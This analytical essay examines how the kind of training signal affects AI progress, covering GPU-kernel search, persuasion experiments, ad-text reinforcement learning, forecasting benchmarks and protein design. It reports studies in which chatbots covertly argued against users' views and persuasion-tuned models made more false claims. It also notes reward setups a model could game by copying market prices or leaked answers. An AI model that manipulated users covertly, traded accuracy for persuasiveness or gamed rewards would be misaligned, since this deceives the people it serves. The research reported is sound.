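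The evidence that TTT-Discover beats evolutionary search with the same model is weaker. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, did worse than TTT-Discover on all three constants when both used gpt-oss-120b and the same number of attempts. But the comparison is unfair to OpenEvolve, because its prompts grew so long that many attempts hit the length limit before the model had finished. On the cell-data task, OpenEvolve scored 0.70 and TTT-Discover scored 0.71.

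### Making a GPU program faster

GPUs are the processors used to train and run most AI models, and a GPU program for one operation is called a kernel. Speed is an unusually clean metric for kernels because it can be timed directly and faster code saves money. GPU Mode, an online community of kernel programmers, had held a contest for TriMul, an operation that DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold relies on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave their model a slow but correct kernel and trained it to write faster ones.

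The grader ran each new kernel on a fixed set of inputs. A kernel that gave wrong outputs or took too long scored zero. Otherwise its score was inversely proportional to the geometric mean of its running times, so halving the time on a quick input counted as much as halving it on a slow one. Cutting the time from 2,000 microseconds to 1,900 raises the reward by only 5%, even if the improvement requires a new idea. This is another reason to give the best attempts extra weight.

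TriMul consists of some large matrix multiplications surrounded by many small operations. A simple kernel writes the result of each small operation to memory and reads it back for the next, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The best kernel combined several of these operations so that the intermediate results never went to memory. It also stored numbers in 16 bits, which reduced the data to move, and used the chip-maker's library for the large multiplications.

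On Nvidia's H100 processor, this kernel took 15% less time than the best human entry. On the older A100 it took less than half as long, and on AMD's MI300X it took 38% less time, although training used timings only from the H100. The contest organisers wrote that the approach resembled the best human solutions but was better executed, because most people had not combined the more complex operations. They also warned that 16-bit numbers, which the rules allowed, could cause numerical problems in full-scale use.

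In a second GPU Mode contest, on part of the software that runs DeepSeek's models, TTT-Discover's kernels were slightly slower on average than the top human entry on all three machines tested. The researchers had timed kernels on a different processor from the one in the contest, which may have hurt the results. But the TriMul kernel did well on processors not used in its development, so this may not be the full explanation.

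The researchers repeated the TriMul run on the H100 with some parts of the method removed to find out which ones mattered. The times come from their own test system and differ slightly from the contest's figures.

| Weight updates | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Towards a higher average score | No | 5,329 |
| Towards the best scores, adjustable β | No | 5,274 |
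| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Towards a higher average score | Yes | 1,986 |
| Towards the best scores, fixed β | Yes | 1,484 |
| Towards the best scores, adjustable β | Yes | 1,203 |

The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds. Reusing earlier solutions without training made the model's best kernel 2.6 times as fast as with neither method, but still slower than the human one. Training without reuse made it less than 2% faster. Adding training to reuse gave a further 1.7-fold speedup, which made the kernel more than four times as fast overall and faster than the human one. There is no single correct way to divide the improvement between the two methods, because each makes the other more useful. Reuse brings the model close to good solutions, and training then makes it better at improving them.

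The choice of objective mattered almost as much as training itself. Training to raise the average score cut the time by only 4% when added to reuse, while the full method cut it by 42%. These figures partly reflect luck because each is based on the best result from a run, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. A simpler rule for choosing starting solutions gave 1,329 microseconds, also faster than the human-written kernel.

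General progress in programming is harder to sum up, since most software has no single number to improve. A model can also lead in mathematics without leading in programming, even though both fields have exact checkers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

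TTT-Discover needs a score that rises gradually, so it can't currently work on a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, where a proof either passes the checker or fails. AlphaProof handled pass-or-fail scoring by training on easier versions of the problem, some of which it could already solve. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort also used an easier problem, but its staff put the Euler proof into the agents' prompts. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the agents learned from that proof by reading it and needed no weight update.

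## What can a model learn from data on how audiences react?

There is no exact test for whether a text is persuasive, so training a model to persuade depends on data about how audiences react. Cotton-Barratt expected quick progress because such data is plentiful. By 2026, language models were changing people's opinions in text conversations more than champion debaters did. But the researchers who showed this had only told the models how to argue and had not trained them to persuade. Experiments that used audience reactions to improve a model's writing found gains, most of them modest.

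### Learning from changed opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. In them, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, such as whether the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if living costs rise. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model argued for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect was the difference in points between the participants' average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

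The researchers used the results of their first experiment to improve the models in two ways. In the first, they finetuned two open models, the 8-billion-weight and 405-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They predicted each participant's final rating from the issue, the participant's starting opinion and personal details, then chose the conversations where the actual rating most exceeded the prediction. This resembles a single round of expert iteration, except that the conversations came from several models.

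The other way was to train a reward model. The researchers cut each of 56,283 conversations into partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on. They finetuned GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next reply and later ratings of the conversation, because these extra tasks helped prevent overfitting.

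In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest. The persuading model's weights did not change, so the experiment measures how useful a learned persuasion score is for choosing among replies, but not what reinforcement learning against that score could achieve.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
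|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model chooses replies, leading commercial models | +0.63 |
| Finetuning on the most persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much pretraining computation | +1.59 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.43 |

Without the reward model, the open models had an average effect of 7.3 points. Adding it made them about a third more persuasive. According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9. That made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

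The commercial models gained less, and in one of the two experiments they gained nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were more alike, which gave the reward model less variety to choose from. Reinforcement learning might avoid this problem, because it changes which replies the language model writes.

Finetuning on the best conversations probably failed because one person's reaction is a poor guide to a conversation's quality. Some participants were ready to change their minds whatever the model wrote, so choosing the conversations with the largest changes selects for those people as well as for good arguments. The reward model was trained on the same noisy data, but it could learn from weak arguments as well as strong ones.

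A one-paragraph instruction increased the model's persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did. The researchers tested eight prompts, including a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective was an instruction to use facts and evidence. Prompts based on moral values, or on listening at length before arguing, were less effective than the basic one.

General post-training can matter even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. That exceeds the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from using a hundred times more pretraining compute. OpenAI has not published enough about either version to show which part of the training was responsible.

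The small gain from personal information suggests that an argument that works on one person tends to work on others too. A score learned from one group's reactions should therefore be useful for another group.

### More claims, less accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were accurate. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Finetuning on the most persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

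The prompt for facts and evidence had a larger drawback. With it, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the different prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so a model can be more persuasive by making many claims even if some are wrong.

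The false claims don't seem to have helped. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell by another 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of making so many claims.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, personalisation and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the conditions they tested. About 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

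### Against debaters and canvassers

None of these results includes a human baseline, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports several. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or a model. The human persuaders included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

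The debaters helped choose the ten policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
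|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models beat every group, and no individual persuader had an estimated effect above the models' average. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

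In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers prompted commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, but did not finetune them for persuasion. In the opinion experiments, they used the request for information that had worked best in the 2025 study, so audience data contributed only by helping people choose among eight instructions. The developers' general finetuning, which usually draws on human judgements of answers, may also have taught the models to be convincing. Cotton-Barratt was right about how soon models would persuade well, but these experiments don't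 show that training on audience reactions was the reason.

The models' advantage came from writing a lot very quickly. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The models' factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So the models outperformed these debaters per conversation, but not per word. The software also blocked copying and pasting, so debaters could not use prepared text as they might in a real campaign.

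Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Training a model on such reactions would barely penalize it for inventing facts.

### Eight weeks in ordinary use

In these experiments, people were paid to have a conversation about the chosen issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 registered American voters used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever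 the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a broader measure combining three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

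The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the argument, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. When it brought up the subject, it typically wrote 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users for whom the researchers had predicted more openings saw the argument more often, but their opinions changed no more than other users' did.

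Timing explains some of the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose chatbot had a chance to bring up basic income in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations, but still under a third of the open conversation's effect.

Velez and colleagues used only a prompt, which they deliberately kept restrained. A model trained for covert persuasion might be more persuasive, but a company would have trouble collecting the training data, because most conversations would contain no attempt at persuasion and the rest would produce tiny changes in opinion. Even the restrained prompt made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

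### Likes and clicks

Social networks and advertisers already record reactions on a much larger scale. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring And Improving Persuasiveness Of Large Language Models*, searched 180 million posts by company accounts on Twitter for pairs from the same account that had similar content, appeared within 45 days of each other and received clearly different numbers of likes. They found 1.57 million pairs. Comparing posts from one account removes much of the effect of fame, since a dull post from a famous brand may get more likes than a small firm's best one.

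A model with 13 billion parameters was finetuned to predict likes and to turn the less popular post of a pair into the more popular one. On new pairs, it picked the more popular post 81% of the time. GPT-4o scored 62% after seeing ten examples, and guessing would give 50%. The finetuned model still scored 77% on companies it had not seen and 78% on posts from a later period, so what it learned applied beyond the brands and period in its training data.

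People may be poor at predicting how audiences will react. Singh and colleagues examined more than 1,000 advertisements from a large company and found no significant correlation between the budget marketers gave an advertisement and its results. But budgets are only an indirect sign of what marketers expect to work, and the researchers did not have marketers judge the same pairs of posts as the model.

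The evidence about writing is weaker than the evidence about prediction. To score newly written posts, the researchers mostly used another model trained on the same kind of data, which may make the same mistakes as the finetuned model. It generally scored the finetuned model's posts higher than GPT-4o's but lower than the human posts that had earned more likes.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The first versions of the tool used a 7-billion-weight Llama model that Meta had trained to imitate selected advertisements. Jiang and colleagues trained this model further on click rates, and Meta tested the result on real audiences. This is the clearest case here of finetuning on an audience metric.

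Many advertisers had already tested several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. The researchers marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner and fitted a reward model to these choices. A reward model trained to predict the click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise

predicted reward − β × KL − α × length

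The first two terms are the standard objective. The third subtracts a small amount, α, for each token, because the model otherwise tended to write advertisements that were too long.

In a ten-week trial, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or the imitation model. Advertisers with the new model got a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.03), a relative increase that would raise a 1% rate to about 1.07%. They also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which suggests they found more of the model's text worth accepting. Advertisers could edit or ignore the model's suggestions, so the trial measured how well people did with the model's help. It shows that training on the metric beat imitation, but it did not compare the model with professional copywriters.

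*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* also reports that reinforcement learning made small models considerably more persuasive. The training environments were built from records of people persuading each other.

### Why a verifier gives a stronger signal

A proof checker needs one run to decide whether a proof is correct. Finding out which of two messages is more persuasive can take tens of thousands of people. Suppose 50% of people respond to one version of an appeal and 51% to another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people who must see each version is then about

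n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The first factor is 7.84, the second is 0.25 + 0.2499 = 0.4999, and the squared difference is 0.0001. This gives about 39,000 people per version. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number.

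Detecting an improvement takes a larger sample when the response is rare. If 1% of viewers click on an advertisement, detecting a relative improvement of 6.7% in clicks takes about 360,000 views per version. If one click in fifty leads to a purchase, detecting the same relative improvement in purchases takes about 18 million views per version. Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks for this reason, although advertisers care more about sales.

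A reward model can learn from many pairs of texts even if the result for each pair is unreliable. If only 1,000 people see each version of the appeal, the better one will come out ahead about 67% of the time. Over many such pairs, the random errors tend to cancel out if the same features of a text keep appearing among the winners.

Audience reactions are too noisy for developers to ask people about every attempt a model makes in training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training scored about 5.3 million attempts, and showing each one to 1,000 people would take 5.3 billion readings. Developers therefore have to use a reward model to predict the audience's reactions, even though some of its predictions will be wrong.

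Noise also averages out only if it is unrelated to the text. Advertising systems try to show each version to people who are likely to respond, so two versions with the same target audience may reach different people, and one can score higher because of who saw it. Likes have a similar problem, since they come from people who saw the post and cared enough to react, while readers who disliked it may leave no record. Random assignment solves this, as in the political experiments, but most of the cheap data that platforms collect does not come from random assignment.

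Lasting effects take time to measure. In the 2026 experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A model trained on immediate reactions will be good at producing them, but developers who wait to measure lasting effects will have less data, and it will be older. Citations would be an even slower measure of scientific writing because they build up over years, and they also depend on the author's reputation.

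Audiences also differ from one another and change over time. The small benefit of personalisation and the Twitter model's success on later posts suggest that this is manageable over a few years. But neither result shows how people would react if most of the messages they received came from models trained on the same score. Unlike a correct proof, which stays correct however many people copy it, a phrase that attracts clicks because it is unusual may stop working once every advertiser uses it.

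### Wording or structure?

Cotton-Barratt was most confident in the prediction for the case where wording matters more than structure. There is good statistical reason to expect training on reactions to improve sentences first. Far more short texts than long arguments have measured effects, and a useful phrase can appear in thousands of those texts, while a five-step argument may appear only once. If that argument fails, a single score doesn't show whether the order was wrong, one step was weak or the reader was stubborn.

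The largest datasets are designed mostly to teach wording. Singh and colleagues paired posts with similar meanings, although some pairs emphasised different parts of the same web page. Meta's model rewrote advertisements that were only a few sentences long. Success on such tasks is weak evidence about whether a model could learn to construct a better essay.

The political experiments are more informative because the reward model chose whole replies and was meant to predict the final change in opinion. It affected content as well as wording. When it chose the replies, the open models made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, those extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the models gained. The rest could have come from better-chosen claims, better wording or a better response to what the participant had just written. This calculation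 is rough because the figure per claim comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to the reward model.

The reward model picked one reply at a time, so it could not plan a conversation. Because the candidate replies all came from the same prompt, it also could not switch from an argument based on evidence to one based on a story. Hackenburg and colleagues think it would probably have worked better if it could choose among replies from different prompts.

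Other results suggest that persuasion depends on more than individual sentences. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, perhaps because the model could answer each person's objections. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. That doesn't show that the arrangement of the claims matters, however, and strategies that organised the whole conversation, such as listening before arguing, worked less well than supplying facts. None of these experiments directly tested whether a model trained on readers' reactions learns to choose the better arrangement, which would require keeping the claims the same and changing only their order and the links between them.

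## Which properties of a task make progress fast or slow?

Noise in a task's score is one of seven properties that affect how quickly training can improve a model at the task. Scoring an advertisement can take hundreds of thousands of views, while scoring a formal proof takes one run of a checker.

Progress depends partly on how closely the score matches what developers want. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but a set of software tests can miss a bug. The longer scores take to arrive, the fewer rounds of training fit into a year. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and if the scores for each step had taken a month to arrive, the run would have taken nearly 870 years. Developers can afford fewer attempts when each one costs more. It also matters whether they can reset the task and have many copies of the model try it at once from the same starting point. GRPO compares each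 attempt with the average of its group, so it needs more than one attempt at each task.

Progress is faster when the metric gives partial credit, because the model can then learn from attempts that fall short. A noisy score slows progress because it can rank a bad attempt above a good one. Progress also depends on how often the starting model succeeds, because training can't reinforce successes that never happen.

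| Task | Exactness | Delay | Cost of an attempt | Repeatable in parallel | Partial credit | Noise | Starting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Exact for games, close for single moves | Under a second per move | Tiny | Yes | Yes, with engine values | Low | High |
| Formal proofs | Exact | Usually seconds | Cents to millions of dollars | Yes | No | None | High in contests, near zero on open problems |
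| Code | As good as the tests | Seconds to hours | Cents to dollars | Yes | Yes, by tests passed or speed | Low | Often high |
| Advertising | Clicks only approximate sales | Days | Cheap to write, costly to test | Partly | Yes | High | High |
| Forecasting | Exact after the event | Weeks or months, but none for past events | Low | Yes, but all attempts share one outcome | Yes | High | High |
| Protein design | Good for binding, weaker for usefulness | Days to weeks | Hundreds of dollars | Yes, in batches | Yes, by binding strength | Moderate | Roughly 10–30% |
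| Running a company | Profit is only one measure | Years | Thousands to millions of dollars | No | Yes | Very high | Unknown |

These ratings are approximate, and a strength in one column can make up for a weakness in another. On average, one success costs the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. At a 1% success rate, that is $2 if an attempt costs two cents, roughly the figure in TTT-Discover, and $30,000 if an attempt costs $300. Training on proofs and code can therefore be affordable at failure rates that would make a laboratory project too expensive.

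### Easy to check, easy to repeat

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei calls this the verifier's law and expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. A task is easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only marked pass or fail. The model can then be updated many times in a short period and learn a lot from each update.

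Tasks differ in how easy it is to check a solution. Wei gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. He also gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in seconds, though it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Developers can sometimes make checking easier by writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests in advance. DeepSeek, for example, built tests for its programming problems.

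The table mostly fits the law. Chess, proofs and code meet nearly all of Wei's conditions, and programs have beaten the best human results in all three. Running a company meets few of the conditions. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that these are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks would therefore be easy to verify even if verifiability made no difference to training. The law is also hard to refute, because a task that AI fails to solve might be unsolvable.

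Proofs are a difficult case for the law because a checker gives no partial credit. Wei answers that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems produces a graded score. This works for training on a large set of problems, some of which the model can solve, but it doesn't help a model working on a single open conjecture. General language models play chess only at the level of a strong club player, although chess is about as verifiable as a task can be. This is consistent with the law, which concerns how easy the training would be, not whether developers have done it.

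The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can practise it in parallel on a simulator that behaves the same way each time. Code is ideal because developers can make a thousand identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and set an agent to work on each. They can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them, even though it would be easy to check whether an agent bought the right item. Wei's conditions cover running many checks at once, but not running many attempts at once.

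Patel's main evidence is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications. Success is easy to verify, but models have improved more slowly at it than at coding or mathematics. Patel acknowledges that this could also be because models see much less good data with images during pretraining, and because an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. A clearer test would be to build accurate copies of common applications and see whether models improve quickly without changing their pretraining.

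The most useful rows for comparing the two ideas are those for tasks that are easy to repeat but hard to score cleanly, or the reverse. Advertising is fairly repeatable, since a platform can show many versions of a text to many people on the same day. But its scores are noisy, and training on them has so far produced a modest improvement in clicks. Repetition makes it possible to average out noise, but it evidently doesn't replace a clean score. An election result is easy to check, but a campaign team can't run the same election a thousand times to learn which of its decisions mattered. Patel puts winning court cases and trading profitably in the same group as elections.

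### Forecasting

Predicting an election is much more repeatable than winning one, because a forecast doesn't change the result. A forecaster gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes. A common metric is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability. If that is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, compared with 0.22 for 60% and 0.25 for 90%.

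On a single question, luck matters more. If the bill passes, the overconfident forecast of 90% gets the best score. Asking a thousand copies of the model doesn't fix this, because all their forecasts are scored against the same outcome. Researchers would need about 660 independent questions of this kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Real questions also aren't all independent, since one election can settle dozens of them.

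Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on questions about past events, which have known answers, but they must keep the model from learning those answers in pretraining or finding them with a search tool. Many papers that claim to beat top forecasters on past questions report such leaks, and *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't accept their results as conclusive. Leaks do more damage in training than in evaluation, because they reward the model for finding the answer instead of reasoning about it. Each new base model also leaves fewer usable questions, because its pretraining covers more recent events.

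Tests on questions about the future avoid this problem, and AI systems now do about as well on them as experts. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. The professionals' lead was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

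The best individual people are still ahead. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the near-tie depends on picking the best bots. Bots did better in a more open contest, the Summer Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held first place and five of the top ten places in late August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that entered.

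Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. *Not So Fast*, from the forecasting company Good Judgment, objects that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, while new AI systems keep entering. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, most of them with short horizons, so much of the benchmark's data is not yet available.

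ForecastBench also illustrates a problem in reward design. On some questions, it shows forecasters the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found that 442 did worse than the price they had seen and none reliably beat it. A model trained on such a metric could do very well by copying the price, and the reward would do little to make it learn anything else.

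These results provide little evidence about finetuning on forecasting scores. An AI forecaster is usually a leading general model with scaffolding that guides it through research, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some companies may also train on resolved questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models without special scaffolding are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Most of the skill therefore seems to come from the general model. If models learn enough from other tasks, they can improve at a task even when its slow, noisy metric makes it hard to train on directly.

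This weakens Patel's argument a little. Patel lists profitable trading among the skills that are hard to train because nobody can replay a market. Alexander later described start-up founders who said their AI forecasters were making large profits, including one whose system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. These stories are weak evidence, since founders who lost money have less reason to talk, but they suggest that training a skill may not require a simulator for that skill.

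### Protein design

Biologists often want a protein that binds to a particular target, since many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. Computers can generate thousands of candidate designs, but someone has to make the proteins and test them in a laboratory to find out which ones bind.

OpenAI tested its general models on this task in November 2026. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets in its first experiment. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%. The two figures come from different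 experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

Starting from existing proteins made the task easier and raised the success rate. In a second experiment, the models rewrote the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new sequences bound (70%). They also redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 redesigns still bound (66%).

Anthropic reported a higher rate for new designs three months earlier. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models designed proteins for 16 targets, 15 of which gave usable measurements. Two outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 (27%) bound their targets. Claude used specialised open-source programs to generate and score candidates, so this too was a test of a model working with tools.

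Neither experiment tested finetuning on binding results. OpenAI credits the models' reasoning and code for its designs. Claude worked from a prompt of about 16,000 words, which Anthropic had improved over several test campaigns. The prompt explained how to choose part of a target, use the programs and rank designs, but Claude made the decisions.

Claude optimised its designs against a score computed from three programs that predict how proteins fold together. The score mainly measured how confident the programs were in the predicted fit. On 3,532 earlier designs with known results, a closely related score reached an average precision of 0.66, where 1 would mean ranking every successful design above every failure. The score was also useful in the new experiment, where 49% of the designs Claude ranked first for a target bound to it, compared with 27% of all designs. But about half of its first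 choices failed, so a model trained only on such a score would learn the prediction programs' mistakes along with the biology.

OpenAI's results show a similar gap between computed scores and laboratory tests. MotifBench checks by computer whether a design keeps a required feature and its intended overall shape. OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. OpenAI had not yet confirmed the internal model's result in the laboratory.

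Cost is the other obstacle. Claude had 24 hours and a computing budget of $10,000 to deliver 30 designs for a single target, or up to $333 per design. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate in these single-target campaigns was 35.1%, so each successful design cost up to about $950, excluding laboratory work. Training can require many attempts. A single training step for R1-Zero used 512, which is more than OpenAI's 322 designs and about 39% of Anthropic's 1,320.

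Claude compared well with human-led work on one target, even without training on laboratory results. It succeeded with 28 of 90 designs for proteins that bind to RBX1, whereas an earlier open competition had produced 9 successes from 245 new designs. Claude's best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the winning entry when a laboratory measured both on the same plate. Claude had the advantage of working later, and its reading list included results from earlier competitions.

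Automation can shorten the wait for experimental results. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a system in which GPT-5 designed experiments, software checked that they were feasible, robots ran them and the results went back to the model. The system increased the yield of a protein-production process by 27% and cut the cost of reagents from $60 to $26 per gram. Robots make experiments easier to run in parallel, but they can't make cells grow or reactions finish much faster.

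### How much can one attempt teach?

Even a perfect score may contain very little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result, measured in bits, is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is highest when p is 50%, where it equals one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It falls to 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because nearly every result at 1% is a failure that developers would have expected. A success at that rate gives 6.6 bits, but it happens once in a hundred attempts.

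Toby Ord compares this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model can learn up to that much from each token of text. A trained model can predict most tokens fairly well, and Ord estimates that they provide about 3 bits each for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single bit, and Ord guesses that it may write a million on the hardest agent tasks. At a million tokens per bit, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation.

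Ord argues that reinforcement learning is very good at taking one narrow skill past the human range, as it did in Go, but poor at teaching many skills at once. Pretraining on all kinds of text improved models at thousands of tasks nobody had planned for. Ord expects fewer of these unplanned gains as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that reinforcement learning will produce broad ability than to doubt that it can produce superhuman performance on a chosen metric.

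Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that some bits of information are more useful for learning a task than others. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens while looking for the smallest factor of 30,031. Imitating a worked solution would teach it the wording as well as the arithmetic, while the reward is a single bit that depends only on whether it finds 59. Millidge describes that bit as all signal, and most of the information in ordinary text as noise for the task.

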